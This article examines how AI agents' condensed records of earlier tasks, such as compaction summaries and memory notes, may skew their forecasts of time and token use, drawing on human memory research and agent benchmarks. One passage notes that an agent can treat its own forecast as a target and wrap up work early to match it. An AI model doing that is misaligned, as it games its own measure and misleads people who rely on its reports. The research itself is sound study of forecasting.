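# How agents' records of past tasks distort their forecasts of new ones

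## What agents record about past work and how they forecast

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task through software tools. It reads files, runs commands and looks at the results, repeating these steps until it stops. The harness is the software that gives the model its tools, runs its actions and manages the text it receives. Before assigning a task, a person may want a forecast of how long it will take, what it will cost and whether the agent will succeed. An agent that has done similar work may have a record of it, usually one far shorter than the work itself. If the record leaves out the slow and difficult parts, forecasts of time and cost based on it could be too low.

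In an invented example, a developer asks a coding agent to fix an import error that stops a Python project's tests from running. The agent reads code for five minutes. It corrects the import path and runs the tests, which fail (minute 18). It installs an older version of a library, and a different module breaks (minute 34). It rearranges the package, creates a circular import and undoes the change (minute 51). Then it finds and deletes a leftover copy of the module in a build folder, and the tests pass. The job has taken an hour, including 46 minutes on three failed attempts.

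One task like this, from instruction to stop, is an episode. Its run log, or trajectory, is the complete stored sequence of messages, tool calls, outputs and timestamps. At the end, the agent also writes an accurate one-line note for later sessions: "fixed the import bug, tests pass". The next morning, a new session starts with that note in its context, and the developer asks how long a similar error in a sister project will take to fix. The agent relies on the note alone, which covers only finding the fault and running the tests. Those steps took about 14 minutes of the original hour, so the agent answers 15 minutes, but the job takes an hour again.

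### What the model sees when it forecasts

An agent's forecast of how long a task will take can be shaped by the prompt, by whatever record of earlier episodes the new session can see, and by general knowledge from training. In *AgentTime*, a benchmark of how well agents predict and control their own runtime, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) gave the agent the text of the task and asked how many minutes it would take to complete. Training data presumably includes a great deal of human writing about how long programming jobs take. It may also contain tool calls with timestamps, from which a model could learn typical durations. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko raise this possibility, but their experiments could not separate it from assumptions about generation speed.

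The researchers write that a language model "has no internal clock and can only infer time from context". It cannot tell a ten-minute wait for a test suite from a two-second one unless some text shows the difference. Run logs are full of such text: a test report that ends "Finished in 2.34s", file dates in a directory listing, dates in the version history, the model's own remark that a step should take about ten minutes. When the researchers removed these cues, agents became much worse at estimating how long a finished task had taken.

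The session in the import story has none of this. According to Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent Claude Code, each session starts with a fresh context window, which is the span of text a model can take in at once. An agent with tools could still search for the old log or compare dates in the version history. If it doesn't, its forecast is based on one line and general knowledge of import errors.

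### The kinds of record and how harnesses make them

The fullest record is the run log. While an agent works, the harness normally sends the whole trajectory back to the model at every step. *CoACT* (2026) explains that this makes the cost of a run climb quickly as the trajectory grows. A long trajectory also eventually overflows the context window. In *Inside the Scaffold*, Rombaut (2026) read the source code of 13 open-source coding agents and found seven strategies for dealing with this growth. The crudest, in mini-swe-agent, is to keep everything and crash when the context window overflows. OpenCode keeps about as good a record for forecasting as an agent can have, storing all messages, tool outputs, token usage and costs in a database so that a resumed session has the complete history.

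Truncation cuts text by rule, without a model judging what is important. A sliding window, for instance, keeps the most recent turns and drops the rest. Agents tend to stop when something works, so a window over the last few turns of the import episode would keep the deletion and the passing tests but drop the three earlier failures.

Masking keeps the sequence of actions but replaces old tool outputs with a placeholder. OpenCode does this to outputs older than the most recent 40,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), and Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a built-in option to clear old tool results. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a harness that shortens outputs before they enter the history, for example by replacing a long command result with a note that the command ran and produced 312 lines. A masked log of the import episode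 would still contain four rounds of editing and testing, so a reader could count the attempts, but the printed timings would be missing.

Compaction replaces a long working history with something shorter, usually a summary written by a model, so that the agent can continue. Anthropic's *Compaction* describes a service that generates a summary when the input passes a threshold, by default 150,000 tokens. The service places the summary in a special block and continues from there, and on later requests it drops everything before the block. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* includes a variant that keeps the latest turns word for word and summarizes only the older ones. Repeated compaction produces summaries of summaries. In a harness that *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) tested, a separate model call receives the oldest events and the existing running summary, then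 writes a text that replaces those events.

The summarizing model's output depends heavily on its instructions. Anthropic's default prompt calls for anything that would help the agent continue, "including the state, next steps, learnings etc." Inspect, an evaluation framework from the UK's AI Security Institute, has a similar default. According to UK AISI's *Compaction*, it calls for an overview of the task, its current state, important discoveries, next steps and context to preserve. Neither prompt calls for a record of how long anything took or how many attempts it needed. A model might include those facts anyway, so the prompts alone don't prove that summaries lack them. But the prompts are meant to help an agent continue its current task, and forecasting a new one requires different information. *AutoCompact* (2026), which trains an agent to choose when to compact, counts failed attempts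 among the information that becomes stale as a task moves on. That is sensible for finishing the task, but failed attempts may be the most useful part of the log for predicting the next one.

A memory file carries notes from one session to the next. Claude Code writes its own, and Anthropic's documentation says these notes cover facts about the user, corrections, ongoing project decisions and pointers to outside information. The agent leaves out anything it could work out from the code, including "debugging fixes", and many sessions produce no notes at all. At the start of a session, the harness loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of an index file, whichever comes first, and the agent opens more detailed files when it needs them. The harness also stamps notes with the time of writing, which shows how old a note is but not how long the work it describes took.

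Larger stores need retrieval. In the common design, software converts each stored note into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. It converts the current request in the same way and returns the few notes with the closest embeddings. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, distinguishes episodic records of concrete events, semantic records of general facts, and procedural records of reusable skills. The import episode could become a dated entry about that hour, a rule that leftover build files cause import errors in this project, or a script that clears the build folder. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half*, describe distilling episodes into facts and skills as the way agents improve from experience. However, a record of the episode can include how long the work took, while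 a rule or script has no natural place for that information.

Record fidelity is how closely an agent's record agrees with the run log on duration, effort, failures and outcome. An auditor can't measure it without the log, which may no longer exist. In the versions Rombaut examined, OpenHands left its event history untouched and compacted only the model's view of it, whereas Aider overwrote old messages with their summary. Claude Code deletes old session transcripts after a retention period but keeps the memory files. OpenAI's server-side compaction returns an encrypted item that people are not meant to read, so an auditor can't inspect its wording or see what it omits. Saving the logs should therefore be the first step.

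### Three places where distortion can enter

The most obvious place for distortion to enter a record is when it is written. When a person or program reduces an hour of work to one line, the line leaves out the 46 minutes of failure. Colaco and Lahjouji (2026) point out in *What to Keep, What to Forget*, a survey of compaction methods, that in agent memory another model call nearly always judges what matters, and any mistake it makes is stored permanently. Some methods omit intermediate steps by design. Context-Folding, which they cover, lets an agent branch off to do a subtask and then keeps only a summary of the outcome.

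Selection can distort forecasts even when every note is accurate. Suppose an agent has done ten import fixes, seven quick and three very slow, but has notes only on the quick ones. A forecast from those notes will be too low, and checking each note against its log won't reveal why. A store that holds only successes would probably also make forecasts too low, since studies cited by Rombaut have found that failed runs tend to be longer. Retrieval adds a second round of selection. Du identifies the bottleneck in large stores as returning the most useful records, not merely the most similar ones. For a forecast, the useful record might be a slow job whose description looks nothing like the new request.

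Forecasts can also go wrong because of how a model uses a record, and a better record would not necessarily fix this. A model given the line "import bug, 60 minutes, three failed attempts" may still forecast 15 minutes, because import errors are usually quick. Given only the line about passing tests, it may add a generous margin. It can also copy a past duration without noticing that the new job is three times the size.

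The three can affect one another, because what an agent retrieves affects what it does, and what it does determines what it writes down next. Colaco and Lahjouji describe a self-reinforcing version, in which an agent stores a wrong lesson that then biases every later retrieval. A note that import bugs are trivial would be such a lesson.

### Units and measures of a forecast

An agent can forecast a task's wall-clock time, token use, number of steps or chance of success. One of these can be high while another is low. For example, a test suite that runs for nine minutes is a single step and may use very few tokens. A record can also keep one and lose another, as when a masked log keeps the steps but omits the timings.

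People waiting for an agent care about wall-clock time, but it depends on how fast the provider serves the model that day and on when timing starts. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko timed sessions externally, from the delivery of the task to the end of the session. Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, timed from when a request was sent to when the response was complete, including network delay. Token and step counts depend less on serving speed, and token counts correspond more closely to what the user is charged.

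For the quantities that have a size, the basic measure is the forecast ratio, the forecast divided by the actual value. Above 1 the forecast was too high, below 1 too low. To describe the size of the misses regardless of direction, turn each one into a factor of at least 1 by taking the larger of forecast/actual and actual/forecast. The geometric mean of those factors (multiply the *n* of them together and take the *n*-th root) is the typical deviation, and 1 is perfect. Suppose the agent forecasts 15 minutes for the import job that takes 60, and 40 minutes for another job that takes 10:

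> Forecast ratios: 15/60 = 0.25 and 40/10 = 4; geometric mean √(0.25 × 4) = 1
>
> Typical deviation: √(4 × 4) = 4

This agent's forecasts are typically wrong by a factor of four, but they have no bias on average because its overestimate and underestimate cancel exactly. The arithmetic mean of the two ratios is 2.125, which wrongly suggests that the agent tends to overestimate. Both the bias and the typical size of the error are worth computing because they have different remedies. Multiplying every forecast by a constant can remove a bias, but it does not help when errors scatter in both directions.

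Forecasts of success need a separate measure, because a single run either succeeds or fails. This measure compares the forecast chances with the share of successes over many tasks. If an agent gives itself a 90% chance on each of 20 tasks and completes 12, its forecasts were 30 percentage points too high.

### A chain of two links

The hypothesis is that agents' records make past work look shorter or smoother than it was, and that this distortion shifts their forecasts. It borrows from psychology, where one explanation of why people underestimate how long their own tasks will take is that they remember earlier ones as shorter than they were. Agents could have the same problem simply because the harness dropped the slow parts of past work from the record.

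Whether a record is distorted and whether it affects a forecast need separate evidence, because a model may ignore a badly distorted record or make a poor forecast from a flawless one. Researchers can test the record by comparing it with the run log, without collecting any forecasts. To test the record's effect on the forecast, they can give the same model the same new task with different records and compare its answers. For example, one session could include a one-line record without a duration, and another could include the same line with the true duration added.

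A forecast's accuracy also doesn't show whether the record distorted it. In tests so far, agents' forecasts have mostly been too high, as both Ofengenden and Andriushchenko and Garikaparthi found, so a record that makes past work look quick could accidentally make a forecast more accurate by lowering it. Sometimes the low forecast is right. An agent whose notes include the trick with the build folder may fix the next import error in 14 minutes, because it learned where to look from the three failed attempts.

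## Do people remember tasks as shorter than they were?

People often remember tasks as shorter than they were, at least familiar tasks that last more than a couple of minutes. It is less clear how far this explains the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long their own tasks will take even when similar tasks took longer. Suppose someone has written ten reports, each in about a week, and expects to finish the eleventh in three days. They may be ignoring how long the earlier reports took, or they may remember them as taking less than a week each.

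### Two explanations of the planning fallacy

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed in 1979 that people neglect past experience when they make forecasts. A forecaster can take an inside view, imagining the steps of the job at hand, or an outside view, looking at how long similar jobs took. People tend to take the inside view, and the job they imagine usually goes to plan. *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994) found support for this across a variety of academic and nonacademic tasks. People concentrated on their plans when making predictions, and they explained past experiences in ways that made them seem less relevant. They also underestimated their own completion times but not other people's.

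In their 2005 memory-bias account, Roy, Christenfeld and McKenzie argued that people do consult their memories when forecasting, but remember tasks as shorter than they were. People rarely know exactly when a task began and ended, especially if they spread it over several sittings, so most remembered durations are estimates. Someone could therefore take the outside view, carefully basing a forecast on similar past tasks, and still allow too little time.

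Reminding people to think about the last time they did a task should improve their forecasts if they have accurate memories but neglect them. If they remember the task as shorter than it was, the reminder carries that error into the forecast, and they need a measured duration instead.

Griffin and Buehler published a comment on the memory-bias account the same year, and Roy, Christenfeld and McKenzie replied. The title of the reply refers to the "coexistence" of memory bias with the planning fallacy, so they were not offering a complete replacement for the older explanation. The two can coexist because the planning fallacy involves two gaps, as Hadjichristidis, Summers and Thomas describe it in *Unpacking Estimates of Task Duration*: people expect to finish sooner than they do, and also sooner than they remember finishing comparable tasks. Remembering tasks as shorter than they were can explain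 the first gap but not the second. If a job took 60 minutes, and someone remembers it as 50 and expects to repeat it in 40, a forecast based on memory alone would have been 50. Memory bias therefore explains half of the 20-minute error, and something else, such as an optimistic plan, has to explain the rest.

Researchers on the two sides have also tended to ask different questions. Roy, Christenfeld and Jones (2012), in *Actors, observers, and the estimation of task duration*, point out that Buehler and colleagues had people predict when a task would be finished, often in relation to a deadline. A finishing date depends on interruptions and competing work. The laboratory experiments on memory mostly timed a few minutes of continuous work, so they provide little evidence about projects delayed by either.

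### Origami rabbits and the effect of practice

If people underestimate how long tasks take because they remember past tasks as shorter than they were, they shouldn't underestimate a task they have never done. But if they underestimate because they imagine everything going to plan, they should underestimate new tasks the most, since they have no memories to correct their forecasts.

Roy (2014), in *Belief in optimism might be more problematic than actual optimism*, reviews evidence, much of it from Roy's own research, that whatever distorts memories of duration also distorts predictions in the same direction. In the most direct test of novelty, experimenters at the University of California, San Diego, had 45 students make three origami rabbits without watches or a clock, and secretly timed them. Twenty-three students looked over the instructions, predicted how long the job would take and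 then did it. Their median prediction was 20 minutes, but the job took 11. The other 22 did the job first and then estimated how long it had taken. Their median estimate was 10 minutes, but the job had taken 13.5.

The students overestimated the unfamiliar task before doing it and underestimated it afterwards, as one would expect from the memory-bias account. But the setting may have raised their predictions, since students could have assumed that an experiment would last an hour at most and guessed downwards from there. Many also gave round numbers, exactly 20 minutes before the task or exactly 10 after it.

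In a second experiment, 544 students practised by making one, three or nine rabbits. Either immediately or after ten minutes of unrelated tasks, some estimated how long this had taken, while others predicted how long three more rabbits would take and then made them. The experimenters scored each answer as the logarithm of estimated time over actual time. Assuming base-10 logarithms, among students who had practised on three rabbits, remembered times were about 87% of the actual time and predicted times about 93%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

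Practice lowered both kinds of estimate. With memories and predictions combined, the ratio was about 1.08 after one rabbit, 0.91 after three and 0.78 after nine. The ten-minute delay also lowered it, from about 0.96 to 0.89, but the experimenters' measure of effect size was about ten times larger for practice than for delay.

The experiment is decent support for a link between memory and prediction, but different students gave the memories and the predictions, so it can't show that a person who remembers a task as shorter also forecasts a shorter time. The experimenters accepted that practice might affect memory and prediction separately, but thought a link was the simpler explanation. Across all the conditions, remembered times came to about 0.85 of the true time and predicted times to about 0.97, so as a group, the predictions were more accurate than the memories. That doesn't fit well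 with the view that people would forecast well if they consulted their memories.

Practice also made the predictions more consistent. The average error, ignoring direction, fell from 2.9 minutes among students who had made one rabbit to 1.4 among those who had made nine. Some of that improvement comes from the job getting quicker, since shorter tasks tend to produce smaller errors. An experienced person's forecasts can still be more biased than a beginner's while being more consistent, so a constant correction would help the experienced person more.

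### Short tasks, long tasks and their parts

Whether people remember a task as shorter than it was depends on how long it took. According to Vierordt's law (1868), people looking back overestimate short durations and underestimate long ones. Roy and Christenfeld (2008), in *Effect of task length on remembered and predicted duration*, found this pattern in both memories and predictions of tasks lasting between 1 and 15 minutes. People tended to underestimate long tasks and overestimate those under two minutes, so someone whose day consists of one-minute jobs might remember every one of them as longer than it was.

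The law could explain part of the origami result. Students who made nine rabbits had worked for about 18 minutes, and those who made one had worked for about 4, so the first group could have remembered their task as shorter than it was just because it took longer. Task length explains the predictions less easily, because everyone who made a prediction was estimating the time for the same three additional rabbits.

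The same session can produce both errors. Roy, Burns and Radzevick (2019), in *Unpacking, summing and anchoring in retrospective time estimation*, recruited 400 people online and kept 381 who followed the directions. Participants heard a song and a news report, each just under three minutes long, and filled in a questionnaire between them. Nobody told them that they would have to estimate durations. Afterwards they estimated the length of each part, then of the whole session. Their estimates of the parts added up to more than the true total, but their median estimate of the whole was too low, at 10.9 minutes for a session that took 12.1. They underestimated the whole even though they had just estimated the parts and the whole also included time spent reading instructions.

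This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people store a duration and later read it off. Roy and colleagues also found that people's first estimate influenced their later ones. People tended to overestimate the length of the news report, and when it came first, they also gave higher estimates for the questionnaire and the whole session. In another experiment, the researchers told participants the correct length of the first in a series of short films. This changed the pattern of errors in later estimates but didn't make those estimates more accurate.

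### People who did the task and people who watched

People may remember their own work as quick because they like to think of themselves as quick. An onlooker has less reason to flatter the worker, so researchers can test for this motive by comparing how long workers and onlookers remember a task taking.

Roy and colleagues paired up 216 students and flipped a coin to decide who in each pair would work and who would watch. Workers either counted 250 sheets of paper into stacks of ten or circled the spelling errors in a one-page story of 614 words. Both students estimated how long the worker would take, or had taken. The experimenters chose these tasks because a person might want to seem fast at counting paper but thorough at checking spelling.

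The counting task took a median of 6.8 minutes, but the median estimate was 5 minutes, combining workers and onlookers and both kinds of estimate. The spelling task took 3.8 minutes, and the median estimate was 4.1. Workers and onlookers both tended to underestimate the counting and overestimate the spelling. From this experiment and a second one on memory, the researchers concluded that how much people remembered about a task explained the bias better than their involvement in it.

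This disagrees with what Buehler and colleagues found when they compared people's predictions for themselves and for others. Observers in their study and a similar one read the instructions and some of the other person's written thoughts, without watching the task, and often predicted a later finish than that person did. Three other studies found no difference in bias between people doing a task and people judging it from outside. Motives do matter sometimes, as Roy's review acknowledges. For example, people expecting a tax refund predicted earlier completion dates for their forms than people not expecting one did, but submitted them no earlier. The paired experiment shows only that bias can occur without such a motive.

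### Giving people the measured time

If people underestimate new tasks because they remember past ones as shorter than they were, giving them measured times should make their predictions more accurate. Roy, Mitten and Christenfeld (2008) tested this in three experiments in *Correcting Memory Improves Accuracy of Predicted Task Duration*. In the first two, one on paper counting and the other on essay writing, students learned how long they had actually taken on a similar task before they predicted the next one. For the third, the researchers went to places such as fast food restaurants and video arcades and told people the average time others had taken. Roy and colleagues report that the information made predictions more accurate in all three experiments.

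People forecast better after an experimenter told them how long the task had actually taken. This is the most useful result for anyone who keeps records, but it doesn't by itself show that bad memories caused the original errors. People who remembered the time correctly but ignored it would also improve once they were told the right number. The third experiment is an even weaker test of memory, because forecasters saw an average of other people's times, which doesn't correct anything they remembered themselves.

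Researchers had earlier asked people to recount their past completion times, think of surprises, or break the task into parts, and this mostly did not make their forecasts more accurate overall. Forecasts improved when people were given measured durations but mostly not when they recalled durations themselves, as we would expect if the recalled durations were wrong. Roy's review also cites some support from outside the laboratory, in studies where software developers predicted a new project's length more accurately when they used data on how long similar projects had taken.

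Thinking about how long an earlier task took may slightly improve people's estimates of a new one, even without a measurement. *The Effects of Previous Misestimation of Task Duration on Estimating Future Task Duration* reports an experiment in which two groups did a pair of unrelated laboratory tasks. Only one group estimated the length of the first task after finishing it, and that group then underestimated the second task less than the other. The researchers took this as a sign that people learn from their own misestimates.

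### Why a memory might come out short

Robert Ornstein proposed in 1969 that people judge a past duration by how much memory the event takes up. The less they have stored, the shorter it seems. In a later version, the number of remembered changes matters more than the total amount stored. Either version could explain the effect of practice. With repetition, the separate folds of a rabbit merge into a few larger units, so the ninth rabbit leaves less in memory than the first. Both are also consistent with the difference between counting paper, which repeats the same motion, and reading a story for mistakes. Vierordt's law, with its turning point at two minutes, would have predicted an underestimate for the story, which took longer than that to check.

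The origami paper lists other possible explanations. People may find a well-practised task easier to recall and take that ease as a sign that it was quick. They may also exaggerate how much they have improved. None of the experiments above clearly distinguishes between these explanations.

Roy's review describes another possibility, that people rebuild a task's duration from a general impression. On this view, someone asked how long last Tuesday's drive to work took starts from a typical drive and adjusts for what they remember of that day. A person predicting tomorrow's drive does the same. If their figure for a typical drive is too low, the memory and the forecast will both be too low, even though neither caused the other.

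People can also base a forecast on the task they have just done. Thomas, Handley and Newstead (2007), in *The role of prior task experience in temporal misestimation*, had people perform two tasks in succession and found that the length of the first biased predictions for the second. After a longer task, people overestimated a shorter one that involved similar mental steps. After a shorter task, they underestimated a longer one, even when it involved different steps. The researchers attribute this to anchoring, in which people start from the first task's length and adjust too little. This explanation competes with the memory-bias account, because anchoring could produce a bad forecast even when people remember the first task accurately.

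Another possibility is that people compress events when they recall them, skipping the uneventful stretches so that half an hour of waiting shrinks to the moment when it ended. This is an appealing explanation for long projects, but it probably isn't needed for the laboratory results, since someone who has just folded a rabbit has had little time to forget any of the steps.

People can also judge a task to be shorter without leaving out any of its steps. Hadjichristidis and colleagues asked 101 students to imagine getting ready for a date after a run and to estimate how long it would take. Some read a version that mentioned a step at the start, taking off their running clothes, and others read one that mentioned a step at the end, putting on the clothes they had chosen. The second group gave shorter estimates. They listed no fewer activities than the first group when asked what they had been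 thinking of, but they allowed less time for each. The researchers suggest that people imagine activities in less detail once they think of them as past. The experiment tested predictions, so it is only indirect evidence about memory.

### Developers who thought AI had made them faster

The laboratory tasks lasted minutes and meant little to the people doing them. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, collected expected, remembered and measured speeds for people doing their ordinary jobs. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 experienced developers, who completed 246 tasks, averaging two hours each, on software projects they knew well. The researchers randomly decided, for each task, whether the developer could use AI tools.

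Before starting the tasks, the developers forecast that AI would reduce their completion time by 24%. After the study, they estimated that it had reduced it by 20%. But tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, these figures correspond to a forecast of 76 minutes, a remembered time of 80 minutes and a measured time of 119 minutes.

The developers gave one overall judgment about the difference AI had made, which required them to imagine how long the same work would have taken without it. They weren't recalling how long a task took, so their error isn't simply memory bias. Each developer had done about 15 tasks of varying difficulty and never did the same task both with and without AI, so the slowdown would have been hard to notice. Although they misjudged AI's effect, they had a reasonable sense of which tasks were big. The correlation between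 their forecasts for individual tasks and the actual times was 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it.

The "measured" times were also the developers' own reports of how long they had spent on each task. Together, those reports showed that work with AI was slower, but the developers concluded that it had been faster, even though the records contained the information needed to correct that belief.

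The slowdown probably no longer holds. METR (2026) ran a follow-up from August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, covering more than 800 tasks. With AI, the original developers took an estimated 18% less time and the new ones 4% less, but both uncertainty ranges included no effect. METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger, because some developers refused to join so they wouldn't have to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks for the same reason. These estimates don't show whether the gap between remembered and measured speed has closed.

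People may misjudge how long work with AI takes partly because it feels easier. In *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked 401 people to predict completion times for 24 simple tasks and had another 836 people do them. Predictions for unaided work were accurate on average, but tasks done with AI took almost a minute longer than predicted. AI assistance did not reduce completion time overall, but it made the work feel 0.61 points easier on a seven-point scale. If people assume that easy work is quick, they could believe AI sped them up when it hadn't. Yu and colleagues compared predictions with other people's times, so they tested expectations rather than memories.

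Using AI tools does not necessarily correct people's overestimates of the time they save. In an experiment reported in *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), participants expected AI to save 55.7 seconds on a simple task, but it saved 7.5. Participants who had already completed some tasks with AI were less inclined than others to agree that later tasks were faster to do alone.

In a May 2026 survey, METR (2026) asked respondents how much AI tools had multiplied the value of their work. They said 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026. METR's own staff gave lower answers than any other group, possibly because they knew about the earlier gap between perceived and measured productivity. The survey had no measurements to compare the answers with, so it can't show whether anyone remembered correctly.

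### What could carry over to an agent's records

The laboratory tasks, such as folding a rabbit, involved no real setbacks, whereas the agent with the import bug lost 46 minutes to three failed approaches. The experiments show that people can remember a whole task as shorter than it was, but the concern about an agent's record is that it leaves out parts of the task. The human results make the agent hypothesis worth testing, but applying them to agents is an inference.

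The storage-size idea has the closest counterpart in agents. If a model judges an episode's duration by how much its record contains, a one-line note will make an hour of work look short. Practice could make this worse, because an agent's harness may replace detailed histories of a repeated kind of task with a general rule, much as a person's separate memories of folding merge into a routine. A note that mentions only the quick final step might also lower a forecast, as the mention of getting dressed did for the students.

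Anchoring could affect agents too, even when their records are exact. An agent that recorded one hour for fixing an import bug might then forecast too little time for a migration that will take six.

Other features depend on human memory and have no obvious equivalent in a file. A note changes only when a person or a program rewrites it, not over a ten-minute delay, so the number of compactions matters more than the note's age. A stored timestamp isn't subject to Vierordt's law either, although a model estimating a missing duration might make errors that look similar.

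The biggest difference between agents and people is that software can record exactly when an episode started and stopped. The memory-bias account depends on people not having that information. A harness could add the duration to every note in a few words. If forecasts from those notes were still too low, a short remembered duration could not be the reason.

Even an exact duration needs a definition. Some developers in METR's follow-up found it hard to report how long a task had taken, because they often worked on something unrelated while an agent ran. An agent's log can be ambiguous in the same way if the session sat idle overnight until someone approved a command. The time from start to stop might be 14 hours, of which the agent worked for one, and a later forecast could be badly wrong if the note didn't specify which duration it gave.

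## Measuring how wrong agents' forecasts are

Before attributing a bad forecast to a record, an auditor needs to know what the agent forecasts without it. Suppose an agent reads its one-line note about the import bug and forecasts that the next such bug will take 15 minutes. If it also forecasts 15 minutes in a session without the note, the note probably made no difference. Baseline forecasts, made without records, show how far off the agent already is and in which direction.

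Agents mostly overestimate how many minutes a task will take but underestimate how many tokens they will use.

### Forecasts of wall-clock time

The best evidence on how well agents forecast the time a task will take comes from Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, who took 222 tasks from 18 existing benchmarks. Some were science questions that take a minute or two, and others were programming or research projects that can take hours. They tested three agents: Anthropic's Fable 5.1 in Claude Code, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra in its Codex harness. In one session, each agent forecast how many minutes it would need for a task, and in another it did the task with no time limit. The sessions started fresh, so the agents had no records of earlier work.

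Separate sessions for forecasting and working matter because an agent can treat its forecast as a target. If it writes "20 minutes" at the start of its working session, it may wrap up at around 20 minutes, which would make the forecast look better than it was.

| Agent | Forecasts that were too high | Median forecast | Median runtime | Typical deviation | Forecast ratio (geometric mean) | Slope |
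|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 15 min | 6 min | 3.8 | about 3 | 0.89 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 66% | 15 min | 10 min | 2.9 | 1.4 | 1.12 |
| Fable 5.1 | 63% | 15 min | 13 min | 2.6 | 1.3 | 0.89 |

All three agents usually forecast too much time. Fable's median forecast was only two minutes above its median runtime, but its individual forecasts were typically off by a factor of 2.6. For a ten-minute task, that means a forecast of either 26 minutes or just under four.

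The last column comes from fitting a line to the logarithms of the forecasts and runtimes:

> log(forecast) = α + β · log(runtime)

The slope β describes how forecasts grow with the length of the task. If β is 1, a task that takes ten times as long gets a forecast ten times as long, and if β is 0, every task gets the same forecast. An agent that always forecasts triple the true time also has a slope of 1, so β distinguishes agents that overestimate by a constant factor from agents that can't tell long tasks from short ones.

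Sol's slope of 0.89 means that its forecast grows about 7.8-fold when the runtime grows tenfold, which is fairly close. Its error is larger than Fable's mostly because it overestimates by a steady factor. If its errors are roughly log-normal, dividing all its forecasts by three would reduce the typical deviation from 3.8 to about 2.6, the same as Fable's, but no constant factor would remove the remaining error.

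The slopes are approximate because the agents did each task only once. Random variation in the runtimes tends to flatten a fitted line, so the true slopes may be slightly steeper. Some answers were also hard to score. Fable gave no number for six tasks and answered zero, which has no logarithm, for two others, while Astra forecast 80 hours for one. Anyone repeating the measurement should decide beforehand how to handle such answers.

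In an earlier study, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko found much flatter forecasts. They gave two older models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, tasks from ProgramBench, in which an agent must rebuild a program from its compiled version and documentation. Both models forecast roughly an hour and a half for most tasks, with slopes of 0.24 and 0.19 respectively. At a slope of 0.24, a task that takes ten times as long gets a forecast only 1.7 times as long.

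Opus's forecasts were more accurate than GPT-5.5's overall, mainly because Opus's runs happened to last about as long as its usual guess. Opus's forecasts averaged 99 minutes for runs that averaged 85, and 64% of them were within a factor of 1.5 of the actual runtime. GPT-5.5's forecasts averaged 72 minutes for runs that averaged 17.5, and only 1% were that close. On runs of under 25 minutes, Opus overestimated as badly as GPT-5.5 did on the same tasks.

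Newer models may be better at this. But the set of 222 tasks also mixes quick questions with long projects, so an agent could get a good slope by recognizing which kind of task it has. The ProgramBench tasks are all of one kind. An agent that only fixes bugs in one codebase will probably get results closer to the flat ones, so it is better to measure its slope on those bugs.

On ProgramBench, Opus 5 and Sol received either the task text alone, the text with the program's documentation, or both plus a sandbox where they could try things out. The extra information did not consistently reduce the error, and it made Sol forecast longer times. So an agent that forecasts more time after reading a detailed record may just be responding to having more to read, rather than learning from the durations in it.

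### Very short tasks and small models

Forecasts were even further off in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, where Garikaparthi tested models on 68 tasks that each needed a single response, such as writing a function or summarizing a document. Most took seconds, and the longest took about a minute and a half. The median forecast was 6.1 times the actual time for GPT-5 and 3.6 times for GPT-4o.

The wording of the question may have inflated these ratios. The prompt included "30 seconds" and "2 minutes" as example answers, and both are longer than many of the tasks took. In another part of the study, GPT-4o's tasks took about 8 seconds and GPT-5's about 19. Multiplying those times by the median ratios gives forecasts of roughly 30 seconds and two minutes, close to the examples in the prompt.

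But the examples can't explain the forecasting errors the models made as agents with tools. Garikaparthi gave them six multi-step tasks, such as building a web page or cleaning up old code. GPT-5 forecast 4 to 25 minutes per task but finished each one in 41 to 75 seconds.

GPT-4o's results on the same six tasks show how much a forecast ratio depends on the runtime. Two runs took about ten seconds, and GPT-4o's forecasts were 11 and 15 times the actual runtime. The other four took just over ten minutes, with ratios between 0.4 and 2. These ratios imply forecasts from about a minute and a half to 20 minutes, a proportionally much narrower range than the runtimes. The four long runs ended within seven seconds of each other, which suggests that a time limit stopped them. If so, the runs were censored, meaning that they would have taken longer to finish than the recorded time, and the true ratios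 were even lower.

Small open models did not share the upward bias. The median ratio of forecast to actual time was 0.78 for Qwen3-8B and 0.55 for OLMo3-7B, and neither model's forecasts correlated significantly with the actual times. OLMo overestimated easy tasks by a factor of 1.8 on average but forecast only 0.39 of the time the hardest ones took.

Garikaparthi also asked models which of two tasks would take them longer. In 11 pairs, the task labelled harder finished sooner, usually because it called for a short, structured answer. GPT-5 chose correctly in only two of the 11. This is weak evidence, because several of these pairs differed by less than a second, but it suggests GPT-5's choices were based on how difficult a task sounded rather than how much it would have to write.

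### Forecasts of token use

Agents tend to underestimate how many tokens they will use. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from software projects on GitHub. Each model worked in the OpenHands harness and attempted every issue four times. In separate runs, the same agent forecast its token use three times for each issue. It could read files and run existing tests before answering, but not write a fix. It forecast input tokens, which the model reads, separately from output tokens, which it writes.

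All eight models tended to underestimate how many input and output tokens they would use. The error was worse for input tokens, where forecasts stayed low even when actual use reached the millions. The forecasts were also a poor guide to which issues would use more tokens. The highest correlation between forecast and actual use was 0.39, for Claude Sonnet 4.5's output tokens.

Most models used less than half as many tokens to forecast a task as to do it, and GPT-5.2 used less than 6% as many. But Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 used more than twice as many tokens on the forecast as on the task, so running the task and counting its tokens would have used fewer.

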